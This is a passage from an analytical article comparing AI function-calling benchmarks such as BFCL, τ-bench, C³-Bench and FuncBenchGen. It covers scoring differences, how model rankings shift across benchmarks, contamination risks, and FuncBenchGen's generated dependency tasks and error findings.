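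The reworded message fails in BFCL and τ-bench because the stored text differs. Liu and Han list a value written in another notation among the differences that can make a model fail a BFCL task. This is less of a problem in practice in τ-bench, since many of its writes take identifiers, as in the call that returns Mei Davis's water bottle. ComplexFuncBench uses GPT-4o to judge the match and instructs it to accept equivalent wording. Yu and colleagues explain how C³-Bench's tree handles the order of calls, but not how closely a value has to match.

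BFCL doesn't check the agent's messages, so stating the wrong refund doesn't affect the score. τ-bench catches the error only if the annotators listed "180" as required text, and even then the check is crude. If the right refund were 80 dollars, an agent that said 180 would pass, because "180" contains "80".

Only τ-bench has a user who can answer the agent's request for permission, but it would also pass an agent that didn't ask. None of the four benchmarks therefore rewards asking in this case.

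An agent that acts at once and repeats the user's wording would pass all four benchmarks, provided it got the refund right. Many people would rather have their bookings handled by an agent that looks up every booking and asks before cancelling it, but that agent would pass only τ-bench.

### Models that change places

No one seems to have published a rank correlation across the four benchmarks. Kovalenko and Redchych report a correlation of 0.98, but it is between two ways of scoring the same BFCL runs, so it can't show whether a ranking carries over to different tasks.

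Comparing scores from separate papers is risky because the settings vary. In one extreme case that Liu and Han cite, Wang (2026) raised a model's BFCL v4 score from 0.00 to 0.96 by changing only the serving adapter, the software between the model and the test. Still, a few scores are close enough in date to make comparing them useful.

OpenAI published ComplexFuncBench scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o1 in April 2025, and C³-Bench reported results for the same three models a month later. The C³-Bench figures here come from runs in which the models could see the earlier calls. All scores are percentages.

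| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexFuncBench | 66.5 | 65.5 | 47.6 |
| C³-Bench, all tasks | 54.9 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| C³-Bench, one call | 60.2 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| C³-Bench, several calls | 41.8 | 44.1 | 39.1 |
| C³-Bench, call after a clarifying question | 39.5 | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| C³-Bench, no call | 78.1 | 81.3 | 93.8 |

o1 comes last on ComplexFuncBench and first on C³-Bench, which looks like a flat contradiction. But o1 is also last on the C³-Bench tasks that need calls straight away. Its overall lead comes from tasks where it should answer in words or ask a question first, and ComplexFuncBench has no such tasks. The two benchmarks therefore agree on the order better than their headline scores suggest. They don't agree on the size of the gap, which is 19 points between GPT-4o and o1 on ComplexFuncBench and 3 to 6 points on the comparable parts of C³-Bench.

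A difference in scoring probably explains more of the disagreement over GPT-5. The model passed 79 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in Cao and colleagues' runs, while the benchmark's code page lists a score of about 60 percent for GPT-4o. On WildToolBench, the later version of C³-Bench, GPT-5 scored almost 6 points below GPT-4o. Many of GPT-5's errors there were redundant calls, which τ-bench wouldn't have penalised if they were only lookups. The two τ-bench scores come from different testers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

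Tencent's own results show another reversal in ranking. Its Hunyuan-A13B scored 61.2 percent on ComplexFuncBench, while the smaller Hunyuan-7B scored no more than 29.2. On C³-Bench, the smaller model scored higher, 68.5 to 63.5. Hunyuan models drafted C³-Bench's tasks, which may have helped the 7B model more.

Rankings within a model family can be more consistent across benchmarks. Salesforce's Llama-xLAM-2-8B beat its smaller sibling xLAM-2-3B by 4.5 points on BFCL's base conversations and by 3.8 points on C³-Bench. Its rank against other companies' models varies more. It finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks in 2026, but it scored 39.1 percent on C³-Bench, 8 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model.

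### Specialised models in longer conversations

Developers trained the xLAM models specifically for function calling. Yu and colleagues report that such models can beat most general models on the first task of a conversation, but lose accuracy most sharply as tasks accumulate. The C³-Bench results below, in percent, are some of those behind that finding, and come from runs in which the models couldn't see the earlier calls.

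| Model | Type | First task | Second task | Fourth task | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-32B | Specialised | 72.7 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 40.6 |
| Watt-8B | Specialised | 68.8 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 38.3 |
| ToolACE2-8B | Specialised | 72.3 | 55.9 | 40.6 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Large | General | 70.3 | 40.2 | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | General | 73.8 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | General, reasoning | 75.8 | 59.0 | 45.3 | 30.5 |

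The individual results don't all fit the finding. Mistral Large, which isn't specialised, falls as far as xLAM-2-32B, and ToolACE2-8B falls only about a point more than Gemini. Some small specialised models fall less, but mainly because they start low. xLAM-2-3B, for example, drops from 42.2 to 28.1 percent.

The results show that a first-task score is a poor guide to scores on later tasks. Two specialised models, ToolACE2-8B and xLAM-2-32B, are level on the first task but almost 9 points apart by the fourth. A likely reason is that their training data contained different amounts of conversation in which users leave out information, but C³-Bench doesn't test this.

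### Training that resembles the test

Training can raise a model's benchmark score without making it much better at other work. The model may have seen the benchmark's tasks or answers, which researchers call contamination, or it may have practised on new tasks in the same form.

A model could easily be trained on benchmark questions and answers, even by accident. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, reproduces multi-turn requests from BFCL v3 and lists the functions in the reference answer beside each one. It also labels these answers for checking by rule, which would make them convenient for training a model by rewarding correct calls. This doesn't prove that any particular model learned from the dataset.

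Training on tasks in a benchmark's format is harder to object to, because it can teach something useful. *Critical-State RL* (2026) studies which turns in BFCL's multi-turn tasks are worth training on. One of its pilots trained a Gemma model on the turn where a function is missing and the model should wait. Waiting is a good habit, but BFCL always returns the missing function on the next turn with a fixed message, so a model could also learn to expect that schedule, which real software doesn't follow.

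There is some evidence that function-calling skill can be narrow. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) took tasks from BFCL v3 and another benchmark, T-Eval, and inserted mistakes partway through correct runs. The model then had to notice the mistake and write the right call, or respond sensibly to a service that kept failing. ToolACE-8B, a specialised model, scored 9.4 percent overall, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size, scored 58.0 percent. When asked whether a mistake had occurred, ToolACE-8B was right 13.0 percent of the time and Llama 83.8 percent.

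Such low scores suggest that ToolACE-8B often failed to answer in the required form, so it may judge mistakes better than the scores indicate. That would still be a failure to transfer, because a developer might well want an agent to explain what went wrong.

The same general-purpose model also recovered from errors at different rates on different benchmarks. GPT-4o recovered from 54.4 percent of its errors on T-Eval but only 28.6 percent on BFCL. Alibaba's Qwen-turbo had a slightly higher recovery rate than GPT-4o on BFCL, at 29.5 percent, but a much lower one on T-Eval, at 35.1 percent.

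However, training on one kind of task can also improve a model on another. *ISE* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs of an agent working with a computer's operating system. The model improved on both ClawEval, which tests similar work, and BFCL v4, and it overtook Qwen3-32B without this training on both. The ClawEval result is limited evidence, because only one of the benchmark's three groups of tasks could separate the models. The BFCL gain is more interesting, because the training runs came from a different kind of task.

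### FuncBenchGen: new functions for every test

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, which creates dependent-call tasks at the moment of testing to prevent memorised answers. The paper counts BFCL v4 and ComplexFuncBench among the benchmarks that are open to contamination and can't vary the depth of dependencies.

FuncBenchGen removes everything from a task except its dependencies. The functions have random names such as `func_yep`, and every value is a random three-digit number. The model gets a few starting values and must find the value of a target variable. Labels on the inputs and outputs show which results fit which functions, but the model must work out the sequence of calls.

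Behind each task is a graph with an arrow from each function to every function that can use its result, and no loops. The tester chooses three things:

- **Size** is the number of functions that the solution needs.
- **Depth** is the length of the longest chain of dependencies. With ten functions and a depth of 1, nine functions feed directly into the tenth. With a depth of 9, all ten form a single chain.
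- **Distractors** are functions that the solution doesn't need. A connected distractor accepts a value from the solution, so it looks relevant. A disconnected one doesn't.

The program first builds a chain of the chosen depth. It then adds the remaining necessary functions at random, without making the chain longer or creating a loop, and adds the distractors last.

A function returns the right number only if all its inputs are right. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no warning, whereas ComplexFuncBench returns an error message when a call is incorrect. The model passes if it reaches the right final answer within twice the minimum number of calls.

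Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models with up to 40 distractors, using five new graphs for each combination of settings. Each model took 200 tests with 5 necessary functions, 450 with 10 and 500 with 20. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
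| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All seven are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. The extra chances to fail in longer tasks only partly explain GPT-5's decline. If it handled each function equally well whatever the size of the task, its 72.5 percent on 5 functions would imply 0.725² ≈ 53 percent on 10, but it scored 38.2. From 10 functions to 20, the same calculation gives 0.382² ≈ 15 percent, which matches its score. The larger graphs were also deeper on average.

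FuncBenchGen's main advantage over C³-Bench, whose dependent tasks also tend to be longer, is that it can vary the depth of dependencies without changing the number of necessary functions. With that number fixed at ten, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90 percent of the time at a depth of 1 and less than 30 percent of the time at depths of 4 to 8. This is much better evidence than C³-Bench's that dependencies themselves are hard. Success rates for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 rose slightly again when the graph was close to a single chain, perhaps because each result was then needed by only one other function.

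Connected distractors lowered most models' performance the most. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none, and Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the distractors made it reason more carefully. When the researchers limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, its success rate on tasks with five necessary functions fell below 20 percent in every setting with distractors.

### What went wrong, and a cheap remedy

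The models almost never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. Depending on the model, 67 to 81 percent of faulty calls used a variable whose value the model hadn't yet found. Nearly all the others used the wrong value for a variable whose value the model had found. In one run, GPT-5 got the right number on its fifth call, but used a distractor's output instead on its ninth.

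GPT-5 made calls too early about four times as often as it used wrong or outdated values, though the paper's abstract emphasizes the latter. These figures count individual calls, so one run can contribute many errors.

Maekawa and colleagues then had each function return its own result and a list of every value the model had found so far, including wrong values from faulty calls. The list gave the model no new information, but GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5 to 81.3 percent on tasks with five necessary functions and connected distractors.

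The settings imply 80 tests in each condition, so the gain was about 15 tests. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement is roughly 5 to 32 points. The remedy helped several other models too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

A developer could add such a reminder to real functions without retraining the model, but would need to select what it repeats. A three-digit number adds almost no text. ComplexFuncBench's services, however, can return as much text as a novel, and repeating all of it at each step would make the values that matter hard to find.

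FuncBenchGen's random names and numbers stop a model from remembering the answers, but its code is public, so a developer could still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. The random names also prevent a model from using common sense, such as knowing that a taxi search needs an arrival time. A low score may therefore understate how well a model would do with functions that have meaningful names.

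FuncBenchGen's rankings also sometimes differ from those of the other benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 46.5 to 12.0 percent on FuncBenchGen's smallest tasks, but lost by 36.3 to 44.1 percent on C³-Bench's tasks with several calls. However, C³-Bench used a preview release of Gemini, and most of those tasks had no dependencies between calls. The scoring rules are also different, because a run with a wasted call can still pass on FuncBenchGen if the final number is right, but not on C³-Bench. GPT-5 averaged 11.5 calls in its successful runs on tasks that needed 10, so many of the runs that put it first on FuncBenchGen would have failed under C³-Bench's rules.
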